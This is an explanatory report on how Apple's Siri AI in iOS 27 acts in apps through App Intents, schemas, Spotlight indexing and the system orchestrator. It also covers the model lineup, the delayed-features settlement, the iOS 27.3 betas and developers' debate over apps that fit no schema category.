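# How Siri AI takes actions in iPhone apps

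## What Siri AI is and how an assistant can operate an app

Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Siri, the assistant that comes with Apple's iPhones, iPads, Macs and other devices. Apple announced it on June 8, 2026, at its yearly developer conference, WWDC, and began releasing it to the public on September 14 with iOS 27, the current iPhone operating system. The old Siri worked best with short, fixed commands, such as starting a timer. Siri AI runs on large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to Apple (2026), it can hold a conversation, answer questions using the web, search a user's messages, emails and photos, take account of what is on the screen, and get things done in apps. How well it acts in apps depends only partly on Apple, because each app's maker decides what the app will let an assistant do.

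Apple still labels Siri AI a beta, meaning that people can use it before it is finished. Apple (2026) launched it in English and scheduled French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish for October. Apple ran a waitlist in the first days, so installing iOS 27 did not give users immediate access to Siri AI, according to MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026). iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and later, but Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro or later, which excludes the standard iPhone 15.

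Christoffel (2026), in *Here are the requirements to get Siri AI in iOS 27*, listed the other Apple devices that can run Siri AI: every Mac with an Apple-designed chip, iPads with the A17 Pro chip or newer, all Vision Pro headsets and any Apple Watch that can run watchOS 27. Apple's press releases of June 8 gave different minimum models for the watch. The Siri AI announcement listed Series 10 and later, while Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) listed Series 9 and later. Siri AI did not launch on Apple TV or the HomePod speaker, though Apple has since promised it for two generations of the Apple TV 4K. It does not run on iPhones or iPads in the European Union, and Apple held it back in China while working through regulatory requirements there.

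### Finding, changing and chaining

News reports often run together three abilities that ask different things of an app and go wrong in different ways.

A user can ask Siri AI to find information, such as which restaurant a friend recommended last week. Siri AI searches Messages and gives the name without changing anything in the app. A user can also ask it to change something. When the user says "Send a message to Mary", Siri AI creates a new message and sends it to her. Other requests require a chain of steps across apps. If the user says "Email my wife this reply" while a chat is open, Siri AI has to work out which reply the user means, carry it from the chat app to the mail app, and have the mail app address and send it.

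A message sent to the wrong Mary may do much more harm than a failed search, which only makes the user ask again. The user also can't count on being able to unsend the message. Requests that take several steps are more likely to fail. If each of three steps worked 90% of the time, and the failures were independent, the whole request would work only about 73% of the time.

Apple's demonstrations tend to mix the three. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* described two from June. In one, Siri found a podcast that someone had recommended in a message and played it. In the other, it took camping recommendations from an email and added them to a packing list in Notes. Both begin with a search and end with an action in a different app, and the search is easy to forget. Axios judged that Apple's AI features were, for now, more about gathering information. Craig Federighi, who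 runs software engineering at Apple, was similarly cautious, telling reporters that it was "very early days" for agents, meaning software that carries out a long task by itself.

### Why an app has to declare what it offers

On an iPhone, every app runs in a sandbox, an isolated space with its own storage. A notes app cannot open a banking app's files, and neither can press the other's buttons. The sandbox protects the owner from poorly written and malicious apps, but it also prevents any assistant from directly operating an app.

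Siri is part of the operating system, so Apple could in principle give it broader rights than an ordinary app has. Siri would still need to know how each app works. A messaging app stores its conversations in whatever format its developers chose, and those files don't show which piece of code sends a message or what information that code expects. An assistant could try to use the screen as a person does, reading the labels and tapping the buttons. Apple instead asks developers to declare, in a form the system can read, what their apps can do and what they contain.

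Apple's first large attempt to let Siri work with other developers' apps was SiriKit, which arrived with iOS 10 in 2016. SiriKit supported a fixed list of request categories, including messages, calls, payments, ride booking, workouts and photo search. Siri could work with a taxi app because ride booking was on the list, but not with a recipe app, because no category covered recipes. Apple later loosened these restrictions, and in 2022, with iOS 16, it introduced App Intents, the framework Siri AI is now built on.

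With App Intents, the developer lists the actions that Siri AI can take in the app. Apple's *App Intents* documentation uses the example of a music app, which might describe its songs and albums and declare an action that plays them. When the developer compiles the app, that is, turns the source code into a working program, the compiler also produces a description of these actions and content types. This description comes with the app, and Siri and other parts of the system can use it. If the developer hasn't declared an action for canceling an order, Siri AI can't cancel one through App Intents, however good its language model is.

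### The parts, and what each one does

Apple engineer Dan Niemeyer shows how the pieces work together in *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, a developer session from the June conference. His sample app is UnicornChat, a messaging app whose contacts are unicorns with names like Glow and Flare.

An app action is one operation that the app offers to the system, such as sending a message in UnicornChat. The developer describes what the action does, names the details it needs, and connects it to the code that carries it out. The things an action handles are called entities, such as each event in a calendar app or each photo and album in a photo app. An entity describes an item's type, how to identify it, and which of its properties matter, such as a title or date. Adding these descriptions doesn't change how the app stores its data.

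Siri can connect ordinary speech with these descriptions only if they also fit a schema, a template that Apple wrote for a common kind of action or content. The schema for sending a message has slots for a recipient and a text. UnicornChat's developer maps those slots onto the app's code and Apple handles the language, so the developer doesn't have to list the ways a person might ask to send Glow a message. Apple groups schemas into domains such as mail, photos and messages. Some schemas are optional, but Apple advises developers to adopt those too because each one adds to what people can ask for.

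In the design that Apple presented in June, Siri could carry out an action from a freely worded request only if the action had a schema. An action without one can still appear in Shortcuts, Apple's app for building automations, and in search results and widgets. A buyer who saw "Supports App Intents" on an app's feature list could therefore learn little about whether Siri AI could operate the app.

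Niemeyer's demonstration also shows that one schema may not be enough. He adds the schema for sending a message but leaves out the related one for drafting it, which is needed because Siri sometimes has to show the user a draft to confirm before sending it. When he tries to build the app, Apple's programming tool reports an error and offers to generate the missing piece.

To find content, Siri AI relies on the semantic index of Spotlight, the search function built into Apple's devices. The index lets Siri AI match content by meaning as well as by exact words. For example, a request for "the messages with Flare about movies" can return messages that mention a film by title but never use the word "movie". Developers choose which properties go into the index. Some content does not suit the index because there is too much of it, it sits on a company's server, or it changes too quickly. Siri then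 passes the user's words to the app, which does the search itself. The developer keeps full control of the search but loses the matching by meaning, so a vaguely worded request is more likely to fail.

Chaining actions across apps requires two more things. The first is onscreen awareness, which is Siri AI's ability to use what the screen currently displays. It works in an app like UnicornChat because the developer has tagged each visible message with its entity, so Siri AI can tell which message "this message" refers to. Second, the developer must offer the content in a form that other apps accept. For example, UnicornChat can export a contact as a generic "person", which a phone app can then call, even if the two developers have never heard of each other. The receiving app either matches the person to a contact it already has or creates a new one.

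The system orchestrator is the part of the operating system that receives a request and decides what to use for it. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reported Federighi's explanation of it to reporters after the June keynote. The orchestrator picks a model, on the device or on a server, based on how complex the request is and how much personal context it needs. It gets personal content from the semantic index and reaches app actions through a component called the App Toolbox. Questions about current events go to Apple's own web-knowledge service.

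One of Niemeyer's examples is the request "text my wife her plane ticket". By Apple's description, the index would supply the ticket, the App Toolbox would supply the action that sends a message, and the orchestrator would combine the two. Apple says in its announcement that the index and the App Toolbox both work entirely on the device, but otherwise mentions the App Toolbox only in passing. Developers can read at length about how to declare an action, but how the system chooses among the declared actions is much less clear.

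### The models, and what Google contributes

Apple's AI features run on five models, which Apple described in a research post in June. Two of them run on the device. The smaller, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. The larger, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. A model that size would normally have to fit entirely in the phone's working memory, but Apple keeps it in the slower storage that holds photos and apps, and loads only the parts that suit the request. The only iPhones on Apple's June list for the larger model are the iPhone Air, the 17 Pro and the 17 Pro Max. One typical use is dictation, where the model turns speech into text with capitals and punctuation.

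The other three models run on servers through Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing requests without storing personal data or exposing it to Apple. One handles images, such as making a picture from a written description. Another, AFM 3 Cloud, handles most general tasks. The third, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, is the most capable, and Apple assigns it complex reasoning and "agentic tool use", in which a model decides which tools to call and in what order. Of the five models, it has the stated purpose closest to chaining steps across apps.

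Apple's published tests of these models show clear gains over the previous year. Human graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answers on 64.7 percent of text prompts and its predecessor's on 8.7 percent. For the small on-device model, the figures were 45.6 and 23.3 percent. The tests covered written answers, image understanding, speech and dictation. None of them measured how often a model picks the right app action and fills in the right details, so they provide little evidence of how reliably Siri AI operates apps.

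In January 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). Gemini is Google's family of AI models. In June, Federighi denied a common interpretation of the announcement, that Siri would become Gemini under another name. He said Apple does not use any of the models that Google deploys to its customers, any of the code in Google's app, or Google Search.

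Apple does use Gemini's output. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said that Apple had trained four of its five models on proprietary data and then refined them with answers from Google's strongest Gemini models. Training a model on a stronger model's output is usually called distillation. He said only that the fifth, Cloud Pro, was similar in quality to those Gemini models. Apple also wrote that all its models came from a common starting point, which it did not identify, so "based on" may mean more than distillation. Apple trained the models on TPUs, chips that Google designs, and runs Cloud Pro on Nvidia processors in Google's data centers. Apple says the privacy guarantees there are the same as on its own servers.

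In his September review, *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) found the models subpar next to the competition even with this help, and he could not see Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple question. He still credited it with three advantages that no other company could match: it is built into the device, it can draw on personal context, and it can act in the apps that people already use. The last two depend on access that comes from the declarations described above.

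### The Siri that Apple promised in 2024

Apple had already announced much of this in June 2024, when it previewed a Siri with personal context, onscreen awareness and finer control over apps. In the best-remembered demonstration, recounted in MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* (2026), a user asked about their mother's flight and lunch reservation, and Siri found the answers in Mail and Messages. Siri only had to search the two apps, without changing anything in either, but Apple still could not ship the feature on time. It advertised the new Siri with the iPhone 16 from September 2024, then postponed the features on March 7, 2025, a delay that MacTech (2026) described as indefinite. Apple then withdrew the advertisements, which had been running for several months, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (2026).

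In *Landsheft v. Apple*, a consumer class action in California, buyers accused Apple of false advertising that misled them into paying a premium for their phones. The National Advertising Division, an American advertising watchdog, had found that Apple's phrase "available now" led people to expect the updated Siri at launch. According to the Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities*, Apple replied that nearly two dozen other AI features were available and that it had always described a gradual rollout. This reply describes the other features fairly but does little to address the one the buyers sued over.

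Apple agreed to pay $250 million over delayed Siri features, and the parties filed the settlement in May 2026. The Next Web put the payments at $25 to $95 per device for roughly 36 million American owners of an iPhone 16 or iPhone 15 Pro bought between June 10, 2024, and March 29, 2025. Even at $25 each, the fund would cover only ten million devices before lawyers' fees, so these payments are possible only if most owners don't file claims. A judge approved the terms in July (Miller, *Apple Siri settlement*, 2026), and owners have until December 21, 2026, to file (AppleInsider, *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features*, 2026). The settlement does not end a separate case that a shareholder, Eric Tucker, brought in June 2025, alleging that Apple's statements about the same features had hurt its stock price and harmed investors.

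## Actions in Apple's own apps, from the June 2026 demonstrations to iOS 27.3

In its June 8, 2026 announcement, Apple gave four examples of actions people could take with Siri AI in Apple's own apps. Siri AI could draft an email from scratch, or edit a set of photos and share them. If a friend texted about a potluck, the user could brainstorm with Siri about what to bring and then add a recipe to Notes. The user could also split a bill with friends in a new Siri mode in the Camera app, through Apple Cash, Apple's service for sending money.

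These requests differ in how much can go wrong. Drafting an email is mostly writing, and a user who dislikes the draft can delete it. The potluck request uses the text message on the screen and general knowledge about food, but it changes only a note that nobody else sees. To edit and share photos, Siri AI has to pick the right pictures, alter them and send them to the right person, so a mistake can reach someone else. Splitting a bill is the only example that involves money, and Apple limits it to eligible devices in the United States. Apple didn't explain in the announcement how the split works, for instance whether Siri reads the prices off a photographed receipt or the user types in each person's share.

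### Demonstrated or only described

Apple previewed a Siri in 2024 that it failed to deliver on time, so viewers in June had reason to ask whether the new software was real. The newsletter appletreats reported in *Big Apple Intelligence updates* that the Siri AI demonstrations at WWDC ran in real time on actual software, which it said caused the noticeable delays between request and response. The delays are slight evidence that the demonstrations were real, because a company faking them would probably have cut the delays out. But the newsletter doesn't specify which requests had delays.

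Axios described two demonstrations, the podcast recommendation and the camping list, neither of which is among the four examples in Apple's announcement. The camping list resembles the potluck request, since both start from something a person received and end with a change in Notes. Apple's announcement describes the email draft, the set of photos and the bill but doesn't record a live run of any of them, so in June these actions were only promised.

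Apple also built AI features into the apps themselves, and these are easy to mistake for features of Siri AI. Users reach them inside each app, so they would work much the same without Siri. In a companion release on the same day, Apple (2026) described many of them under the name Apple Intelligence, its brand for AI features in general. Photos can extend a picture beyond its original edges or shift its perspective. Safari can sort open tabs by topic and watch a web page for a price drop. Calendar can create an event from a typed description, and Shortcuts can create an automation from one.

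The Passwords app goes further than Apple's other apps. With one tap from the user, it navigates a website, signs in and replaces a weak password with a strong one. Apple describes this as acting "agentically". Apple therefore already has software that can navigate someone else's interface, at least for this one task on eligible accounts. Neither June release gives Siri AI this ability inside apps, where it depends on the actions that developers declare.

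### One request, step by step

Suppose a user says "send Anna the photos from Saturday". Johnson's *Siri AI in iOS 27*, a guide written while Siri AI was still in testing, lists a similar sample request: "Send all the photos from today to Eric." Apple has explained the main components that would handle such a request, but much less about the decisions involved. Several of the steps below are therefore inference.

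The user can say "Hey Siri", press the side button, or swipe down from the top of the iPhone's screen and type. The system orchestrator picks a model, as Federighi explained in June. Apple has not said whether a request like this one would stay on the device or go to a server.

The model then has to interpret the sentence, presumably by breaking it into an action (send), a recipient (Anna), a type of content (photos) and a time (Saturday). On a Monday, "Saturday" almost certainly means two days ago. On a Saturday evening, it probably means today, though a user who had spent the previous weekend with Anna might mean that Saturday instead. Rigid commands leave no room for this sort of judgment, which is a good reason to have a language model interpret the request first.

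Finding the photos is better documented. The Spotlight semantic index covers a user's photos, and Apple gives the example of a request to pull up pictures with friends and family from a recent trip. Johnson's samples include photos from "the music festival last weekend" and images with pancakes from 2024, which combine subject and date. A date alone should be easier, because a phone normally records when it took each picture. Choosing which of Saturday's pictures to include is harder. Someone who took 60, including ten screenshots and parking receipts, probably doesn't want to send Anna all of them. Apple has published no rule for this, so it is unclear whether Siri AI would send everything, make a selection or ask.

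Siri AI must also identify Anna. It probably looks in the user's contacts, and may use recent conversations to choose between two people with the same name. If it could not decide, it would probably ask "Which Anna?" These are also inferences.

According to Johnson, the App Toolbox identifies which app tools might be useful for a request. But the user didn't say whether to use Messages or Mail. Siri AI might choose the app the user normally uses to write to Anna, or it might always choose Messages. Apple doesn't specify which in its general description of the toolbox.

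Once Siri AI has an action, it fills in the details. In the scheme Niemeyer presented, Anna would fill the recipient slot, and Photos would have to provide the pictures in a form that Messages could attach. Apple explained these mechanisms to outside developers. Its own apps probably declare their actions in the same way, but this is an inference.

The request contains nearly everything Siri AI needs, since a message with photos doesn't need text. "Send Anna the photos" would be harder because it doesn't specify which photos. If the user had an album open, Siri AI could use onscreen awareness to identify them. Otherwise it would need to ask, and the user could answer in the text bar that, according to Johnson, opens when they swipe down on a response.

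Finally, the messaging app's own code sends the message. Siri may first show a draft for the user to confirm, since the photos are going to another person, but this is also an inference. After the message is sent, Siri gives a short response. Some responses include cards with information from an app, such as a forecast or a list of events, and the dedicated Siri app keeps the conversation. It is unclear whether sending a batch of photos produces a card.

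In most of the undocumented steps, Siri AI has to choose between plausible readings of the request: which Saturday, Anna, pictures or app the user means. If it chose wrong at any of these steps, the message would still send without an error.

### The September release

Siri AI reached the public on September 14. *Siri AI is Now Available Across iOS 27, iPadOS 27* (Qureshi, 2026) summed it up as bringing conversation, onscreen awareness and personal context. Actions in apps were part of the release but not the main selling point.

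The range of actions was still useful. Johnson's sample requests include replying to the email on the screen, adding a meeting to the calendar, moving another to Thursday, putting photos in an album and planning a route to the post office with a stop at a coffee shop. Apple says on its product page that users can compose, edit and send messages. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*, based on the beta, adds timers, stopwatches and alarms, which its reviewer could now control without opening the Clock app or searching through widgets. Only tests can show how reliably the finished version handles these requests.

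The same reviewer's main email app was Gmail, but Siri AI found delivery updates only if the reviewer used the built-in Mail app. For now, what Siri AI can do for someone depends heavily on whether their mail, photos and appointments are in Apple's apps.

New actions in Shortcuts are weak evidence of what Siri AI can do. Viticci lists many changes to Shortcuts in iOS 27 that people can use in automations, including creating a tab group in Safari and avoiding tolls in Maps. But an action can appear in Shortcuts without the schema that Siri AI needs, so Shortcuts may well offer more actions than a user can ask Siri AI to take.

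### What the iOS 27.3 betas added

Apple gave developers the first test version of iOS 27.3 on November 3. *iOS 27.3 beta 1* (Pandey, 2026) reported that the release gave Siri more control across apps, and *Apple releases iOS 27.3 beta 1 with major new features* (Edwards, 2026) called it a major expansion of Siri AI.

*iOS 27.3 Developer Preview Opens Siri AI Integration to Third-Party Apps* (2026), from the news-summary site AiSeek, lists 15 Apple apps with expanded abilities: Mail, Messages, Calendar, Reminders, Notes, Journal, Photos, Music, Maps, Weather, Safari, Files, Preview, Shortcuts and Finder. The South Korean news site Wikitree gave the same number a few days later. iPhone owners would get 14 of these apps, because Finder, the Mac's file browser, does not exist on the iPhone.

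The Wikitree article *애플 시리, 이르면 내년 스스로 목표 쫓는 AI 에이전트로 변신…CEO가 ‘가속’ 압박* (송, 2026) also gives examples of the new actions: organizing Safari tabs, editing messages and carrying out several actions in Photos. For most of the other apps, the coverage reports that Siri AI can do more but doesn't name the new actions, and the table marks these cases "expanded". The middle column lists actions that Apple and others described for the September release, not necessarily actions that were tested successfully.

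| App | Described for the September release | November betas of iOS 27.3 | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Draft an email, reply to the one on screen | Expanded | Apple, Johnson, AiSeek |
| Messages | Compose, edit and send a message | Editing messages | Apple, 송 |
| Photos | Find photos, add them to an album, edit and share a set | Several more actions | Apple, Johnson, 송 |
| Safari | Answer questions about text or an image on a page | Organizing tabs, using the full web page | Johnson, 송, iClarified |
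| Calendar | Add or move a meeting | Expanded | Johnson, AiSeek |
| Maps | Give directions with an extra stop | Expanded | Johnson, AiSeek |
| Files | Find a file | Expanded | Johnson, AiSeek |
| Notes | Add a recipe | Expanded | Apple, AiSeek |
| Weather | Show the forecast | Expanded | Johnson, AiSeek |
| Clock | Control timers, stopwatches and alarms | Not among the 15 apps | Engadget, AiSeek |
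| Camera | Split a bill, give nutritional information about a meal | Not among the 15 apps | Apple, AiSeek |

Apple announced in June that Safari would sort tabs by topic, as a feature of the browser. In the 27.3 beta, the user can ask Siri AI to organize them. The result may look similar, but only the Siri AI version can be part of a longer request.

The entry for Messages is harder to interpret because its description is only two words long. Siri AI could already edit the wording of a message in September, when Apple advertised the ability to "compose, edit and send" on its product page. The new action may edit messages the user has already sent, which people have been able to do by hand in Apple's Messages app for several years. This is a guess, but if it is right, the action would help users correct a mistaken request.

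The second beta followed in mid-November. According to iClarified's *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (2026), it gave Siri access to Health data and to the full web page in Safari. Both help Siri AI answer questions more than they help it act. For example, a user reading a long recipe in Safari could presumably ask about a later step without scrolling to it.

This beta also added daily limits on AI use that depend on the user's plan for iCloud+, Apple's paid storage subscription. Apple had warned in June that some features, such as image generation, would have limits because they rely on powerful server models. If requests with several steps count toward the daily limits, someone who makes many of them could reach their limit before the day ends.

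All of this was still test software in November. 송 reported that Apple planned to release iOS 27.3 in December, and *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027* (Espósito, 2026) included the Siri AI improvements among the changes due by the new year. The September release of iOS 27 did not include these improvements.

### The report about spring 2027

On November 8, five days after the first beta, AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) reported that the next stage of Siri's control over Apple's own apps was several months away. Apple had announced no such date. The likely source is *Power On*, Mark Gurman's Bloomberg newsletter on Apple's unannounced plans. According to Gizchina's *Apple Plans Agent Siri for 2027, China Waits* (2026), an issue published that day covered the same subject, Apple's wish to make Siri more useful as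 rival assistants improve.

Other accounts of the newsletter don't fit the headline. In 송's version, Gurman wrote that support for Apple's own apps could arrive as early as December, and that deeper integration of third-party apps might follow in the spring. AppleInsider's article also has a second title, which says that Siri AI can already control apps and that Apple wants it to do more. The article's description adds that developers testing iOS 27.3 can already use Siri for some tasks.

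The simplest explanation is that AppleInsider mistakenly gave the date for third-party apps as the date for Apple's apps in its headline. Developers will be able to submit apps with Siri AI integrations to the App Store in spring, according to iClarified's *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (2026). AppleInsider may instead have meant a further round of actions in Apple's apps, beyond those in 27.3, but no account of the newsletter describes one. December is therefore the better-supported date for the actions already in the beta, though both it and the spring date could still slip.

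Gurman's main report was that Apple could make Siri work more like an agent as early as 2027. MacDailyNews' *Apple explores agentic AI for Siri so it can finish tasks* (2026) gives the example of tracking a refund, where the user would ask once and Siri would keep checking over the following days. OpenAI's ChatGPT Dots, Meta's Muse and the Grok Bot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI already work roughly this way. The 27.3 actions don't, because Siri AI acts when a user asks and then waits for the next request. Viticci, who relies on agents in his own work, wrote in September that Siri AI had very little in common with them.

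John Ternus, Apple's new chief executive, seems to want this to change. Gurman reports that Ternus told Federighi in a private meeting to speed up the software plans. On the November 2 earnings call, 송 reports, Ternus said Siri AI's architecture left room to add agent features over time. Apple has not confirmed a date or a list of features, and MacDailyNews describes the plans as exploratory. Gizchina adds that users in China would have to wait longer because Apple must first get Siri's basic functions working there.

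## Third-party apps that fit Apple's predefined categories

When iOS 27 came out in September, Siri AI could act on a freely worded request in a third-party app only if Apple had written a schema for that kind of action. Apple had schemas for email, for example, but none for banking. Apple has since opened Siri AI to other kinds of actions in a developer preview.

### What a schema adds

A developer adopts a schema by adding a label to the app's code. In Apple's example, the developer of an email app labels one action `.mail.createDraft`. The system can determine from this one line that the action creates a new email draft. Developers can also label entities and sets of fixed choices, such as low, medium and high priority.

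In reply to svoest in the Apple developer forum thread *Questions for App Intents & Siri Q&A*, an Apple engineer explained that a content schema also lists the properties the system expects, such as the text of a message, and connects them to the Spotlight index. An action schema helps the system decide when to ask for confirmation and what to allow while the device is locked. Sending a message needs different precautions from opening one, and Apple can set these once for every messaging app.

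Because Apple handles the language, the app's code stays the same when Siri adds a new language or dialect, according to Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*. A messaging app built for the English launch should therefore accept requests in French as soon as Siri AI does.

### A messaging app in code

The code below is a shortened version of UnicornChat, the sample messaging app from Apple's June session, with some names changed. It leaves out much of what a working app needs. Lines that start with two slashes are explanations, which the computer ignores.

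```swift
// CONTENT: describe a message, using Apple's template.
// "IndexedEntity" puts the messages in the Spotlight index.
@AppEntity(schema: .messages.message)
struct ChatMessage: IndexedEntity {
    let id: UUID

    // Make the text of each message searchable.
    @Property(indexingKey: \.textContent)
    var body: AttributedString?
}

// ACTION: offer to send a message.
@AppIntent(schema: .messages.sendMessage)
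struct SendChatMessage {
    var recipient: ChatContact
    var text: AttributedString

    func perform() async throws -> ChatMessage {
        // The app's own code does the sending.
        try await chat.send(text, to: recipient)
    }
}

// SCREEN: tag each visible row with the message it shows.
ForEach(visibleMessages) { item in
    ChatBubble(item)
        .appEntityIdentifier(
            EntityIdentifier(for: ChatMessage.self,
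                             identifier: item.id))
}
```

Suppose a user has a chat with Flare open and says "send the last one to Glow". Siri AI can use the tags (Apple calls them view annotations) in the final block to identify "the last one" as the bottom row and get its message. It then looks up Glow among the app's contacts, fills in the recipient and the text, and runs the sending action. The action returns the sent message to the system as an entity.

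View annotations suit screens that show several items, such as a conversation or a list. For a screen with one main item, such as an open document, Apple tells developers to use an older mechanism called NSUserActivity, which describes what the user is doing in the app.

If a developer wrote only the first block, Siri AI could search the app but not operate it. With the first two blocks, Siri AI could also send messages, but it would have no tags to help it interpret "this message".

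Apple recommends that developers test by first running the actions directly from test code, then trying them in Shortcuts, then checking that the app's content appears in Spotlight, and finally making requests to Siri. Only the last stage shows whether Siri AI picks the right action from ordinary speech, so an app can pass the first three and still not work well for its users.

### The categories available in September

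Apple's documentation from late August, about two weeks before the release, lists 13 categories, or domains, whose schemas work with Siri AI and 10 whose schemas don't.

| Where the schemas work | Categories |
|---|---|
| Siri AI | Audio, calendar, camera, clock, files, mail, maps, messages, notes, phone, photos, reminders, system and in-app search |
| Shortcuts, but not Siri AI | Books, browser, journaling, presentation, document reader, spreadsheet, whiteboard, word processor |
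| One particular feature outside Siri | Voice assistants that people in Japan can open with the iPhone's side button; visual search with the camera |

The Shortcuts group is easy to misread. The developer of an ebook reader could adopt every schema in the books category and gain nothing in Siri AI, as an Apple reply confirmed in the forum thread *Shortcut-specific domains?*

Twelve of the 13 categories that work correspond to apps that Apple makes. A developer in *Guidance Needed on App Entities, Intents, and the New Siri* complained about this overlap, saying that Apple's demonstrations led people to expect similar results from other types of apps. SiriKit covered payments, ride booking and workouts, but none of the 13 categories is dedicated to them.

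The exception is the search category, which Apple made available to any app that lets people search for or open content. A shopping app can use it to respond to "Find bicycle". But the category covers only searching and opening, so the user would still have to buy the bicycle without Siri's help.

Developers on Apple's forum gave many examples of apps that didn't fit Apple's categories. One app made charts, another controlled loudspeakers, and a third logged visits to contacts. The developer of the loudspeaker app wanted users to be able to say "set the bass on the bedroom speaker to 4". Food delivery, banking, fitness and car apps have no obvious category either, although the third beta of iOS 27 added queries about a car's battery in July.

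### Fixed phrases, and Morgan's objection

Apps outside the categories could still use App Shortcuts, an older feature in which the developer writes the phrases that trigger an action. In the forum thread *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, an Apple engineer called this the best option for actions that match no category. Each app can offer up to ten actions this way.

Morgan (2026), in *Finally, Apple Frees us from Domains*, gives the example of Elite Hoops, Morgan's app for basketball coaches. Apple has no basketball category. A coach could say "Hey Siri, add a player to a team in Elite Hoops", and Siri would then ask for the team, name, position and jersey number. The coach couldn't give all of these in one sentence and ask Siri to open the team afterwards. Morgan could connect the two steps in a shortcut, but only in advance.

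Morgan argues that developers had to squeeze their apps into categories Apple had picked, and writes that "apps do not fit into pretty little boxes." Apple wanted Siri to understand what apps could do, through a system broad enough for every kind of app, but Morgan thinks it achieved neither goal for apps like Elite Hoops. Morgan also thinks a longer list of categories wouldn't have solved this, because apps vary too much for any set of definitions to cover.

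The limits also affected how content moved between apps. In June, *iOS 27, Your App, and Siri*, a post on Morgan's blog Swiftjective-C, considered the request "email this practice to Jansyn". Apple had defined a standard way for apps to exchange details of a person, but not of a basketball practice. Morgan couldn't find a clear answer on what an app should do with types of content that Apple hadn't defined.

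Morgan still told developers in the same post that if an app fit a schema, they should "absolutely use it". Apple had already trained Siri on the schemas, so Siri would follow the context better and could handle follow-up questions. Schemas also let someone who switches messaging apps keep asking Siri to send messages in the same way, because both developers have used Apple's definition of sending.

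Apple continued to recommend schemas after it stopped requiring them. Voorhees (2026), in *Notes from Apple's Siri AI Labs*, reports that Apple told developers in November that schemas were still their best option because it had already done the work to make sure they functioned. Apple was judging its own work, but it no longer had a restriction to defend. That work is a good reason to offer schemas, but a weak reason to exclude an app like Elite Hoops, which had no schema to use.

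### What developers heard in June

Developers spent much of June trying to find out whether Siri AI would work with custom actions, which have no schema. Apple (2026) had announced that personal context would reach third-party apps "when developers integrate with Spotlight", without mentioning schemas. One of its developer guides said Siri AI would "work better" with actions that had a schema, which suggested that other actions would work too. But the session with UnicornChat presented schemas as what lets Siri carry out an action.

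That session prompted the developer zulfishah to ask for a plain answer in *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*. Zulfishah's app could create a tag and add it to a contact, but no schema covered either action. Albert, from Apple's developer relations team, replied that the upcoming conference videos would hopefully help.

Another developer in the thread had watched three of the sessions and concluded that such apps had no supported path. The developer's example was a hiking app from Apple's own sample code, which has an entity for trails. Trails matched no category, so users couldn't ask Siri to compare two routes. The developer asked Apple to let people propose new categories, or to have the model infer one when an entity was well described. Albert suggested taking the questions to Apple's Q&A sessions.

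Some developers had assumed that custom actions would work. One developer on Apple's forum, believing that Siri AI could act in third-party apps without fixed phrases, asked how an action that takes several minutes should return its result.

In the clearest answer, the engineer told svoest that Siri AI could find an app's content or run its actions only if the content or action matched one of Apple's schemas. Developers could not define their own schemas. The engineer later mentioned App Shortcuts and in-app search as alternatives. If Siri finds no results for a request about an app's content, it can use the search schema to pass the search to the app.

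Apple's engineers seem to have given a different answer about content in the App Intents Q&A. According to a developer in zulfishah's thread, they repeatedly stressed that only actions needed a schema and that Siri AI could discover content without one. They may have meant only that the content would appear in Spotlight's search results, not that it would be available in a conversation with Siri.

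One developer's test supports the stricter answer. *Guidance Needed on App Entities, Intents, and the New Siri* describes trying a sample travel app whose landmarks were in the index but had no schema. Siri returned nothing for "Find Mount Fuji in TravelTracking", although the indexed data did show up in ordinary search on the device. The prepared phrase "Find closest landmark in TravelTracking" worked. When the developer asked Siri to text the landmark's description to Jane, it drafted something like "Niagara Falls is located in North America" instead of using the description stored in the app.

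This evidence comes from a single sample app on test software, but Apple's later wording supports the same conclusion. *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* (Viticci, 2026) quotes Apple's November announcement that Siri AI "can now surface any entity" in the index, including those that fit no schema. The word "now" suggests that Siri AI could not do this in June.

Developers also disagreed with Apple about how closely users had to follow the prepared phrases. In *Does Siri AI work with app Intents that don't fit any Schemas?*, Albert wrote that Siri could now recognize similar wording once a developer rebuilt the app with Apple's latest tools. A developer replied that this was "presently false" and that the phrases still had to be exact. The developer who tested the travel app needed the exact wording or something extremely close.

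In the thread *Will Siri _only_ invoke Schema-based Intents?*, an Apple engineer confirmed only that App Shortcuts would continue to work with Siri AI. Divya Ravi, who signed as a senior iOS engineer but didn't name an employer, wrote in the same thread that the older actions would keep their set phrases, while requests in the user's own words depended on schemas.

Developers looked for ways around the limits. Albert suggested using the schema for creating a note to handle plain-text documents. Another developer proposed building an AI agent into an app and presenting it to Siri as someone to message. Siri AI would use the messages category to send the user's request to the agent, which would carry it out inside the app. The developer hadn't tested the idea.

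### Which apps supported Siri AI at release

Having a suitable category didn't guarantee support. Apple had schemas for email and messaging, but The Star's *Key app developers have yet to embrace Apple's new Siri AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from just before the release, found that Gmail and WhatsApp did not work with the test version of Siri AI. When asked to find something in WhatsApp, Siri AI replied that it had no access to the app's messages.

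Amazon's shopping app offered a little more, since a request for paper towels opened the app and searched for them but did not place an order. The search category allows little beyond that, though the report doesn't specify how Amazon connected its app to Siri. Uber and Lyft had an advantage because they had already set up ride requests for the old Siri, and those actions carried over.

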